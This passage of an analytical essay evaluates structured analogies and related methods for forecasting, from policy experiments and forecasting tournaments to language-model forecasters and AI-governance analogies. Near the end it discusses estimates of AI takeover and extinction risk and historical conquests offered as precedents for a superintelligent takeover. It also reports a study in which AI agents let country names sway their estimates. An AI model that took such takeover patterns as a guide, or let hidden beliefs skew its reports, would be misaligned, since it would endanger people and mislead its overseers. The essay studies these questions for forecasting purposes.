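Savio considers the experts' forecasts comparable to the governments'. The comparison is rather unfair to the governments, because Canada and France had forecast a full year and Savio scaled their figures down by assuming steady take-up. Over the full year, both were nearly right. The French government expected 28% of new cars to come through the scheme, and the result was 26.5%. The American figure may not have been a forecast of demand, since it was the $1 billion that Congress first budgeted, then tripled when the money ran out. So there is little reason to think a handful of experts can match a government's own analysts.

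### Two digital schemes

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) had the most experts of the three studies. The researchers worked with a government office in an EU country that ran two schemes to promote information technology use. One, probably the Greek scheme that Savio had used, paid students up to €400 towards a laptop. The other gave parents free internet safety training and certification, plus two months of broadband. The office had made no forecasts for either scheme and had chosen the incentives ad hoc.

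Of the 300 experts invited, 55 took part. Twenty used unaided judgment and 20 used semi-structured analogies. Ten used Delphi, a survey in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of everybody's answers and then can revise their own. The other five formed an interaction group, which met with a facilitator in a restaurant for three hours. After dinner, each member listed analogues and made a forecast, and then the group shared its analogues and agreed on a joint answer.

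The table shows the percentage errors.

| Question | Outcome | Unaided judgment | Semi-structured analogies | Delphi | Interaction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible students who bought a laptop | 87.0% | 11.6 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Weeks until half of eligible students took part | 3.5 | 214.3 | 145.7 | 111.4 | 71.4 |
| Eligible parents trained | 52.2% | 46.9 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 |
| Eligible parents certified | 31.3% | 56.2 | 44.1 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
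| Eligible parents who took the broadband | 15.0% | 146.0 | 190.7 | 166.7 | 100.3 |
| Average | | 95.0 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 43.3 |
| Average without the question on weeks | | 65.2 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 36.3 |

Nikolopoulos and colleagues report that analogies reduced error by 8.4%, from 95.0 to 87.0. The whole gain comes from the question about weeks. On the other four questions, the average error was about 11% higher with analogies. Leaving out the broadband question instead would shift the result just as far the other way, giving analogies a 26% lead. Both questions had small true values, which inflate percentage errors, as happened with the Canadian scheme. Measured in percentage points, the average error on the four questions about take-up was almost the same, at 18.9 points with analogies and 18.5 without.

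The unaided group's larger average error in weeks came from its members with low expertise. Nikolopoulos and colleagues had classed experts as high or low expertise by their years in the industry and how they rated their own skill at policy forecasting. The 11 unaided people with low expertise missed by an average of 12 weeks, and the spread of their errors suggests that a few guessed a very long time. The nine with high expertise missed by less than two weeks. People who used analogies missed by about five weeks, whatever their expertise.

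The same pattern holds on average across the study's five questions. Analogies reduced the average error of the less expert people from about 125% to 86%, but raised that of the more expert from about 59% to 89%. Nikolopoulos and colleagues write that analogies help more as expertise rises, but their tables indicate the opposite. Analogies may prevent wild guesses by people who know little, while distracting people who already have a good sense of the numbers. The result could also be due to chance, since each of these subgroups had only eight to 12 people.

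The experts recalled only about one analogue per scheme on average, and some recalled none. Those who listed two or three seem to have been more accurate, as in the conflict trial.

The experts were also far too confident. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked each expert for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it 38% of the time when experts used unaided judgment and 36% when they used analogies, so recalling past cases did not reduce their overconfidence. This suggests that the ranges given with high-stakes forecasts based on analogies will also be much too narrow.

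### A space mission

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (accepted for publication in 2019), Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and Nikolopoulos tested the same methods on a very large project. MBA students with at least three years of work experience read a disguised description of a real European mission to another planet, which had five scientific objectives. Two of the questions, on whether the mission would find water and whether it would capture close-up images, were so easy that everyone answered them correctly. The comparison therefore depends on one question, which asked how much of the five objectives the mission would achieve. The students chose from five bands, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

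Litsiou and colleagues report that 22.64% of unaided forecasts were correct, compared with 27.27% for semi-structured analogies and 57.14% for interaction groups. Two of these percentages do not fit the stated sample sizes. The unaided figure matches 12 correct out of the stated 53, but 27.27% is 12 out of 44 when the stated sample is 45, and 57.14% is four out of seven when the stated number of groups is eight.

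If those fractions are right, 12 students gave the correct answer in each session, and the percentage rose only because fewer students attended the second. Litsiou and colleagues describe the change as an improvement of about 20%, but it isn't evidence that analogies helped.

The groups' result is more impressive. If each group had been no more likely to be right than a student using analogies, there would be about a 9% chance of at least four of the seven being right. But the same students used all three methods in the same order. They spent five minutes on the unaided forecast, returned two days later to spend 15 minutes on analogies, and met in groups a week after the start, when they had already thought about the mission twice. The groups also had laptops with internet access, so they could look up similar missions or perhaps the mission itself.

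A better design would have included more than one project and assigned students to different methods at random, or at least varied the order. The mission achieved 80% of its objectives, which fell in the 61% to 80% band, so a student who expected complete success was wrong because of a single objective. A question like this can separate optimists from pessimists without measuring much forecasting skill.

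### The claim of a 40% reduction in error

Armstrong and Green (2018), who devised the method, report a much larger benefit in their review, *Forecasting methods and principles*. They write that structured analogies reduced error by an average of about 40% across ten comparisons from three studies. Litsiou and colleagues repeat the figure, but it is hard to reconcile with an 8% gain in one study and mixed results in Savio's experiments, which the review does not count.

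Eight of the ten comparisons seem to be the eight conflicts in Green and Armstrong's own trial. Armstrong and Green describe the forecasts in that trial as 41% more accurate than unaided judgment, which is close to the 44% increase in the share of correct forecasts, from 32% to 46%. This is a legitimate way to describe the result, but it is not a reduction in error. Error fell by only 21%, since the share of wrong forecasts went from 68% to 54%.

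The study of the two digital schemes provides another comparison, at 8%. The last comparison comes from a 2012 study by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in which raters chose similar films from a database to forecast the box-office revenue of 19 unreleased ones. The errors were less than half those of regression models. This is a good result for analogies, but it doesn't show how they compare with unaided judgment. The researchers also adjusted the forecasts for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel, and few people forecasting a rare event will have a database like the one they used.

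Armstrong and Green probably arrived at their figure by averaging eight comparisons at 41%, one at 8% and one a little above 50%, which gives about 39%. Replacing the 41% with the actual reduction in error lowers the average to about 23%. Also leaving out the films, so that every comparison is with unaided judgment, lowers it to 19%. That average still counts the conflict trial eight times. Counting that trial and the digital-schemes study once each gives about 15%, and including Savio's experiments would make it less certain that there is any gain.

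### Why groups did better

The interaction group in the restaurant had 54.4% less error than unaided judgment. This is the largest improvement of any method in the study of the two digital schemes, but it comes from one group of five people, and much of the improvement existed before they started to talk.

Nikolopoulos and colleagues chose only people with high expertise for the group. When these five forecast individually using analogies, their average error was already about 64%, compared with 87% for the 20 people who used analogies alone. The nine unaided people with high expertise had an average error of 59%. The group's error of 43% was about a quarter lower than that. This reduction is still worthwhile, but comparing people of similar expertise removes about half of the published gain.

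Some of the remaining gain may come simply from combining forecasts. The group gave one joint forecast for each question, whereas the other methods were scored by averaging individual errors. Suppose two people forecast that 70% and 100% of students will buy a laptop, and the answer is 87%. Their errors are 17 and 13 points, an average of 15, but the average of their forecasts is 85%, only 2 points off. Errors in opposite directions cancel when forecasts are combined, even if the forecasters never meet. A fair test would compare the group's forecast with the average forecast of five similar experts who worked alone.

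The Delphi results raise the same problem. The ten experts made their first forecasts with unaided judgment, as the unaided group did, but their average error was 76% rather than 95%, so they were either better forecasters from the beginning or luckier. After seeing the feedback, they reduced their error to 69%. About three quarters of Delphi's advantage over the unaided group therefore existed before the experts exchanged any information. The feedback consisted of the average, highest and lowest forecasts and the reasons for the extreme ones, so shared analogues cannot explain the later improvement.

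The restaurant group did better than Delphi in this trial, but five forecasts from one well-chosen group are not enough to overturn Delphi's record in other studies. In a review by Rowe and Wright that Armstrong and Green summarise, Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, about equal in two and less accurate in one. It also beat ordinary surveys of experts in 12 of 16 comparisons. Delphi's answers are anonymous, which reduces the risk that a confident or senior person will pull everyone towards a bad answer, as can happen in a meeting.

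Nikolopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the group's accuracy to pooling analogues. The restaurant group worked from three analogues for the laptop scheme and four for the parents' scheme, while an expert working alone had about one. A longer list plausibly helps, because one person's only example may be unusual. But the group members also heard each other's reasoning and had to defend their own, and the design does not separate these effects. In the conflict trial, experts who consulted colleagues were no more accurate than those who worked alone, though they had chosen for themselves how to collaborate.

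Savio had his undergraduates forecast each scheme alone and then again in groups of three or four. Accuracy improved, but as in the space study, the group forecasts always came after the individual ones, so practice could account for some of the gain.

A useful further experiment would compare groups that discuss analogues with groups that discuss the question without them, as Nikolopoulos and colleagues suggest. Another would give people a pooled list of analogues but no chance to talk. Savio proposed a similar design, an online version of Delphi in which experts receive each other's analogues and ratings between rounds. An administrator could collect some of the same evidence during a real exercise by recording each expert's forecast before sharing the list, after sharing it and after any discussion.

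## Evidence from forecasting tournaments and from AI forecasters

The largest experiment on structured analogies covered only eight conflicts. Forecasting tournaments include dozens or hundreds of questions, so a single odd case like the Canadian scrappage scheme has little effect on the result. Participants give probabilities, which organisers can score precisely. Organisers can also assign participants to different methods at random, which Green and Armstrong did not do. No large tournament seems to have tested structured analogies alone, but several have produced evidence on the use of comparison classes, a closely related method.

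### Training that began with comparison classes

The main evidence comes from four tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily forecasts of events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly chose some for training.

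The training took less than an hour. It taught a checklist that began with finding a comparison class and its base rate, then covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In later years the project added some political science.

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
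| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The gains are modest, since a 10% improvement is roughly the difference between forecasting 55% and 57% for an event that happens. But they persisted over four years, with 100 to 150 questions a year, and the training required few resources.

The contribution of comparison classes is less clear. In the first year, the project gave another 113 people a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases but did not include comparison classes. Their scores improved by 11%, about as much as with the checklist. Something the two courses shared, such as warnings about bias, may account for most of the gain. The untrained group took no course, so some of the gain may come from the encouragement that any course provides.

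Dropouts may also have skewed the first-year results. The groups began at about the same size, but the analysis included only people who answered more than 30 questions, which left 152 in the untrained group and 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the training drove away less committed volunteers, those who stayed would look better even if they had learned nothing. The second year, which had the largest gain, does not have this problem because its two groups were almost equal in size.

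In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which parts of the checklist they had used in each explanation. Scores were better when they ticked the comparison-class box and worse when they ticked the post-mortem box. The post-mortem result is probably because people often review a forecast after it has gone wrong. The comparison-class result could also depend on who ticked the box and when, because the project never randomly assigned people to learn about comparison classes alone.

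### What accurate forecasters write

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed forecasters' written explanations, because ticked boxes are a poor record of how people reason. They took two explanations for each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without, and trained a program to tell them apart. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The program was meant to detect explanations like the second, and it did so mainly from words such as "last", "year" and "average".

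In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, people whose explanations scored higher for comparison classes were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment tournaments, the correlation was 0.32. Comparison classes could therefore account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first case and 10% in the second. In the fourth Good Judgment year, the program's scores predicted accuracy better than the ticked boxes did, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.15.

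This does not prove that looking for comparison classes makes people more accurate. Accurate forecasters also wrote longer explanations, and longer explanations were much more likely to contain a comparison class, so effort could explain both the accuracy and the comparison classes. Effort is probably not the whole explanation, because comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did. But smarter or better-informed people might forecast well and also happen to cite more past cases.

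The same paper contains a better reason for doubt. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how four features of the Good Judgment tournaments related to accuracy and to the use of comparison classes. The features were training, working in a team, being a superforecaster (one of the top performers whom the project grouped into elite teams), and knowing that the project would judge explanations by how well they followed the checklist. In the table, accuracy is in standard deviations, and the comparison-class score runs from 0 to 1 and is adjusted for explanation length.

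| Feature | Change in accuracy | Change in comparison-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Being a superforecaster | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| Judged on following the checklist | +0.04 | +0.02 |

Use of comparison classes rose by the same small amount in every row, while the gains in accuracy differed almost sixfold. If comparison classes were the main cause of better forecasts, the gains should have been more similar. However, the program is a crude measure that cannot distinguish a well-chosen comparison class from a bad one.

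Rewarding people for following the procedure did not help much either. Among trained people working alone, those whom the project judged only on the checklist had an average accuracy of 0.00, compared with 0.01 for the others. In teams, the figures were 0.18 and 0.21. The people judged on the checklist wrote about a third more. Experts could presumably fill in an analogies questionnaire just as dutifully without forecasting any better.

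The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence on whether working together makes forecasts more accurate, a question the smaller experiments left open. It assigned people to teams at random, and working in a team was associated with about twice as large a gain as training. The analysis covers only people who regularly wrote explanations, which weakens the comparison, but it is still better evidence for discussion than a single restaurant dinner. It doesn't show that sharing analogues was what helped the teams.

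### A short lesson on structured analogies

*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest thing to a tournament test of structured analogies. The researchers recruited 314 people in one EU country, mainly from universities and the public sector, and split them at random into two groups. One group took a 40-minute course modelled on the Good Judgment training. The other took the same course plus 12 minutes on breaking a forecast into parts and eight minutes on structured analogies.

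Between November 2016 and July 2017, participants gave probabilities for 14 geopolitical questions, such as whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention by 30 May 2017. Only 195 people answered enough questions for the analysis. Those with the extra lessons had slightly better scores, with a median of −0.44 against −0.25 on a scale where zero is average and lower is better. Of the 109 people with the extra lessons, 22 (20%) ranked consistently in the top quarter, compared with 14 of the 86 (16%) without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the extra lessons did do better when the full range of scores was compared, but Katsagounos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

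Even a large difference would have been hard to attribute to structured analogies, because more than half of the extra time was spent on another technique. Nobody recorded whether participants later listed or rated any analogues. Eight minutes of teaching, months before some of the questions, is also a weak substitute for having experts complete a questionnaire for each target.

The groups also lost people at different rates. If the groups started at equal size, 69% of the people given the extra lessons stayed to the end, compared with 55% of the others. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The people who dropped out could have been weaker forecasters, which would hide a benefit from the lessons, or stronger ones, which would exaggerate it. Nikolopoulos was again a co-author, so the study is not independent of the earlier ones.

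### Forecasts over 25 years

Tournament questions usually close within a year, but some forecasts about AI governance must cover a decade or more. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues provide rare evidence on forecasts that long in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the probability that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

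| Topic | Experts' Brier score | Other participants | Always forecasting the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders, where errors also grew 2.5 times as fast as they did for proliferation when the forecast period lengthened. A nuclear weapons programme has technical requirements that a specialist can follow, and there may be no equivalent for secession. Choosing experts for an AI forecast poses a similar problem, since a person who understands how a model could cause harm may have no special insight into how a parliament would react.

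The last column shows what a forecaster would have scored by giving every country the same probability, equal to the overall rate of change. Both groups beat this baseline on both topics, even though it uses a rate that nobody could have known in advance. Information about individual countries was therefore useful. Similarity ratings are one way to use such information, but the study didn't test whether they work well.

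These results are based on few people and few events. Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in this period. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how the results would change if history had gone differently. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

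People usually underestimate how fast annual risks add up over a long forecast. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, regardless of what happened before, the probability of at least one occurrence in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual risk comes to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. The formula is useful when analogues cover a shorter period than the forecast, but it would be misleading for events such as new legislation after a disaster, if the chance is highest in the first year or two and then falls.

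### Language models as a source of analogues

In the policy experiments, experts recalled only about one analogue per scheme. Large language models could suggest many more because they learn from a huge amount of writing about the past. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of how academic disciplines use them, reports that the models can generate meaningful historical analogies.

The survey also describes KleioGPT, a tool that answers historians' questions from a chosen collection of documents. Its developers found it helpful for extracting information but had problems with invented facts and with attributing statements to sources. In a structured forecast, an invented analogue might receive the highest similarity rating and decide the result, so someone would have to check each suggested case before adding it to the case pool.

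According to the survey, large models agree with one another more than human annotators do when judging historical material. This could make similarity ratings more consistent, but models trained on the same books may also share the same mistakes.

Even a good analogy may not improve a forecast. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They put 100 questions to four models from 2024, first with a plain request for a probability and then with 37 variations on that prompt. The table shows how some of the variations changed the Brier score. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts.

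| Added instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The simpler analysis treats every answer as independent, although all four models answered the same questions. In the main analysis, which accounts for this, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. The instruction about 100 similar cases is almost the same as one that Green and Armstrong gave to students, who did no better with it. Schoenegger and colleagues then tried combinations of prompts and added two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but again no prompt reliably helped.

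Asking for analogies made no detectable difference, but the test was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Judging by the spread of the results, even the simpler analysis is consistent with anything from an improvement of about 0.02 to a slight loss. The models were also weak by current standards, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.23, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Some questions were poorly suited to analogies, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature one week later. The test also added only a single instruction, which is much less than the full procedure.

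### The effect of names

If models both find and rate the analogues, their existing beliefs may influence the ratings. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents 843 made-up records about a possible attack on an island in 2028. The records mixed historical analogues, expert assessments and military simulations. Some agents read that China was attacking Taiwan, others that Turkey was attacking Cyprus, and others that an unnamed state was attacking an unnamed island. The numbers were the same in every version, and Yang had set the true probability of a decisive success at 58%.

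The agents were more likely to put the attacker's chances above 50% when the names were Turkey and Cyprus than when they were China and Taiwan. Yang had asked them beforehand, without giving them any data, which attack was more likely to succeed, and their answers also tended to favor Turkey. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave nearly the same yes-or-no answers whichever names were used.

An agent's beliefs about Taiwan may be useful, since the name carries real information, but they influence the result without appearing in the record. An agent can decide to use only recent cases, or to trust simulations more than experts, and either choice will look reasonable afterwards. Yang's experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the historical cases, because the records combined three kinds of evidence.

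More specific instructions reduced the effect in a medical version of the experiment. One agent concluded that an exposure caused cancer in every run when Yang called it alcohol, but in only 12% of runs when he called it a vaccine. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 54 after he specified what the agent should estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. The preset rule in structured analogies also limits discretion, but only after the similarity ratings are complete. An administrator who uses a model for the ratings could run it with and without the names of countries and companies, then examine any analogue whose rating changes.

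### Models that already know the outcome

Past events are a poor test of a model's forecasts because the outcomes may be in its training data, a problem researchers call leakage. The descriptions and outcomes of Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts are in print, so a current model might recall the outcomes rather than forecast them. It might also pick analogues that fit the outcomes it recalled, which would make structured analogies look more accurate than they are.

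Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a test of nine models on 470 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before a certain date, but the instruction failed. If it had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions that closed before their training data ended and on questions that closed after.

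A safer test uses events that happened after the training data ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the first days of the Middle East war that began in February 2026. The researchers asked 42 checkable questions across 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, giving the models only the news available at each point. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among several governments. One war is a narrow test, but forecasting how governments would respond to an AI crisis depends heavily on reading such political signals.

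Leakage is a problem when testing the method but much less of one when using it to forecast, because the outcome of a future event cannot be in the model's training data. The outcomes of the analogues may be, but the method is meant to use them.

### AI against professional forecasters

Live tournaments also avoid leakage. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

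| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is a statistical tie between professional forecasters and bots (p = 0.935), as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

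Results from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, are similar. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced the result. However, some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current price. *The copier line*, an analysis of these questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Parity on such questions may partly mean that people and models both stay close to the market price, and a rare AI disaster may have no active market to copy.

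Most Metaculus questions close within months and are about things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Success on these questions doesn't show that a model can forecast how a country would react to a disaster with no close precedent. But given that success, an administrator has little reason to assume that a leading model would do worse than an expert who can think of only one analogue.

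AI forecasters could also make a proper test of structured analogies practical. A researcher could run the same model twice on each open question, once with a plain prompt and once with the full procedure, and score both forecasts when the question closes. Judging by the spread in Schoenegger and colleagues' results, the test would need about 1,250 pairs of forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 improvement in Brier score, and more if several pairs came from the same question. The results might not apply to human experts, but collecting that many forecasts from experts would be far harder.

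## How AI governance research uses analogies, and how the procedure could be adapted

AI governance researchers often compare AI with earlier technologies, especially nuclear weapons. Few do so to forecast, so their work usually lacks similarity ratings, matched outcomes and a rule for combining them. Forecasters can still use it to find candidate analogues and reasons why one case might resemble another.

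### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, excluded works that made no recommendations or barely engaged with a nuclear case, and sorted the rest into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson for AI |
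|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project, first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety work until the last moment |
| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Rival powers might deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arms control treaties | Inspectors could monitor chips more easily than software |
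| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear licensing, liability and incident reports | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set threshold |

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that AI is general-purpose, consists mostly of software and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that researchers use nuclear history in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely similar. It provides concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which some strategists have adapted to AI. It also provides cautionary lessons. For example, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Nuclear history also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear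 work to an international body.

This is a good defence of those uses, but not of forecasting with analogies. The Baruch Plan makes it easier to propose international control of AI without making governments more likely to accept it. A forecaster has to know whether the current situation is like the historical one in the ways that decided the historical outcome.

Nuclear history also contains many possible analogues with different outcomes. The Baruch Plan failed, but in 1968 the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would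 mean. As Hatz reports it, this forecast has no probability or deadline, so nobody could score it.

Hatz also finds that early works often looked to the 1940s for analogues, while more recent ones tend to look to later treaties and regulators. She suggests that the most relevant analogue may change faster than researchers can study it. An administrator should therefore date similarity ratings and check old ones before reusing them.

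### Comparisons with other technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people had already proposed copying how governments or scientists managed them, and also because they differ from one another. The first four rows below follow his comparison, and the last summarises his account of what happened.

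| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Ten states acquired weapons, fewer than President Kennedy feared | Private bodies took over governance, mostly with success | US export controls collapsed and left lasting security flaws | Scientists kept to a pause in the 1970s, but one broke the rules on editing embryos in 2018 |

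Vermeer thinks the answers for AI depend on how the technology develops, so he does not give it a column. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on hardware that governments can monitor, he suggests borrowing from nuclear governance. If the risks are minimal, he prefers the Internet's model. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he looks to genetic engineering and warns against repeating the attempt to control encryption.

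The closest match in the table depends on these assumptions. Suppose that AI is dangerous and has both civilian and military uses. If it also has high barriers to entry and controllable physical assets, it matches nuclear technology on all four features and encryption on two. If it has neither, those counts are reversed. Two people could therefore agree about the danger and the history but choose analogues with very different results because they disagree about AI's barriers to entry and physical assets.

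Vermeer comes closest to a forecast when he says a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks. His two main analogues come from genetics. In the 1970s, scientists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and everyone observed the pause until safety rules were agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California. Decades later, scientists called for a moratorium on editing human embryos meant to be carried to term, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer attributes the different outcomes to the fact that the 1970s research community was small and argued mainly about technical safety, while the embryo-editing debate involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions.

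Vermeer's analysis resembles structured analogies, since it has two cases, their outcomes and some features that might explain those outcomes. But "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, and Vermeer doesn't set a deadline or say how long a pause would have to last to count as a success.

*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023), from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, an alien, a weapon and electricity. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how people use it or what side effects it has. Most entries are metaphors rather than past events, so they have no outcome that a forecaster could match to a target.

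Maas is more interested in how comparisons influence policy. For example, American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that compares a chatbot to a search engine might extend some of that protection to the chatbot's developer, while a court that considers its answers original content might not. The number of such comparisons has grown quickly, and the blog Making Science Public (2025) describes dozens of new papers on AI metaphors.

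Maas writes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for an analogy used to frame a debate, but one used to make a forecast can turn out to be wrong. In both cases, it is useful to ask, as he suggests, which features a comparison emphasises, which it hides and what other comparisons were available.

### How close existing work comes to the five steps

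*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), an informal analysis, is the best example of turning past cases into a probability about AI. To get a starting estimate of the risk from AI that surpasses humans across most tasks, Freitas-Groff counted outcomes in several comparison classes, including intelligent species that displaced others, inventions that people feared and products with serious defects. He gave less weight to the classes he found less informative.

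The estimated probability of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class and the method of combining classes. Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that favours its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. He is right about that, but he chose his weights by intuition, so another analyst could get quite different averages from the same data. It will also be decades before anyone can score a forecast about 2070.

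A 2026 essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, collects far more history. It lists thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. For example, it uses the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires to show how a small, capable force can take over a large society. These cases show that such takeovers are possible, but they cannot be used to estimate how often attempts succeed, because the essay selected cases in which harm occurred.

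A forecaster would also need examples of failed conquests. A Spanish expedition landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In reply to a reader, the essay's author agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

The table compares all these works with the main requirements of structured analogies.

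| Work | Several cases | Similarity scores | Outcomes matched to a target | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 43 works that Hatz reviewed | Yes, in at least six | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Vermeer | Four technologies | No, mostly yes-or-no features | No, but he describes the outcomes | No |
| Maas | 55 analogies, mostly metaphors | No | No | No |
| Freitas-Groff | Several comparison classes | No, but he weights whole classes | Partly, by counting outcomes such as extinction | Yes |
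| *Precedents for the Unprecedented* | Dozens | No | No, only examples of harm | No |

None of the works meets every requirement, and only Freitas-Groff states a probability. Hatz was not looking for ratings or probabilities, so a few of the 43 works may contain some that she didn't mention. Still, the six she singles out for structured comparisons look for common patterns in how governments manage risky technologies rather than try to forecast an event.

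### An adapted procedure

Green and Armstrong designed structured analogies for disputes between a few known parties. Questions about AI governance usually have more parties, longer time frames and a strong chance that nothing will change. The version below is a proposal for handling these differences, and no experiment has tested it.

The administrator begins with a question that has a deadline, such as "Will the United States and China sign a binding agreement to limit AI development by 31 December 2031?" The possible outcomes could be a binding agreement with inspections, a binding agreement without them, a joint statement with no legal force, and no new agreement. The last option is important because governments often discuss a problem for years without acting, and without that option every analogue would have to count as some kind of action.

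The options in Green and Armstrong's trial did not specify timing, but with a policy question the deadline can change which outcome an analogue supports. Suppose the administrator measures time for nuclear weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The superpowers had reached no agreement to control them within five years, but had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty within 25. The administrator therefore has to choose a comparable starting point for every analogue and apply the same time limit to each.

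The wording also has to still work as technology changes. Maas cites American export controls from the 1990s, which defined "high-performance computers" with thresholds that treated the technology as far too static. A question that defines advanced AI by the computing power used in training could have the same problem, so naming the companies or government decisions involved may be safer.

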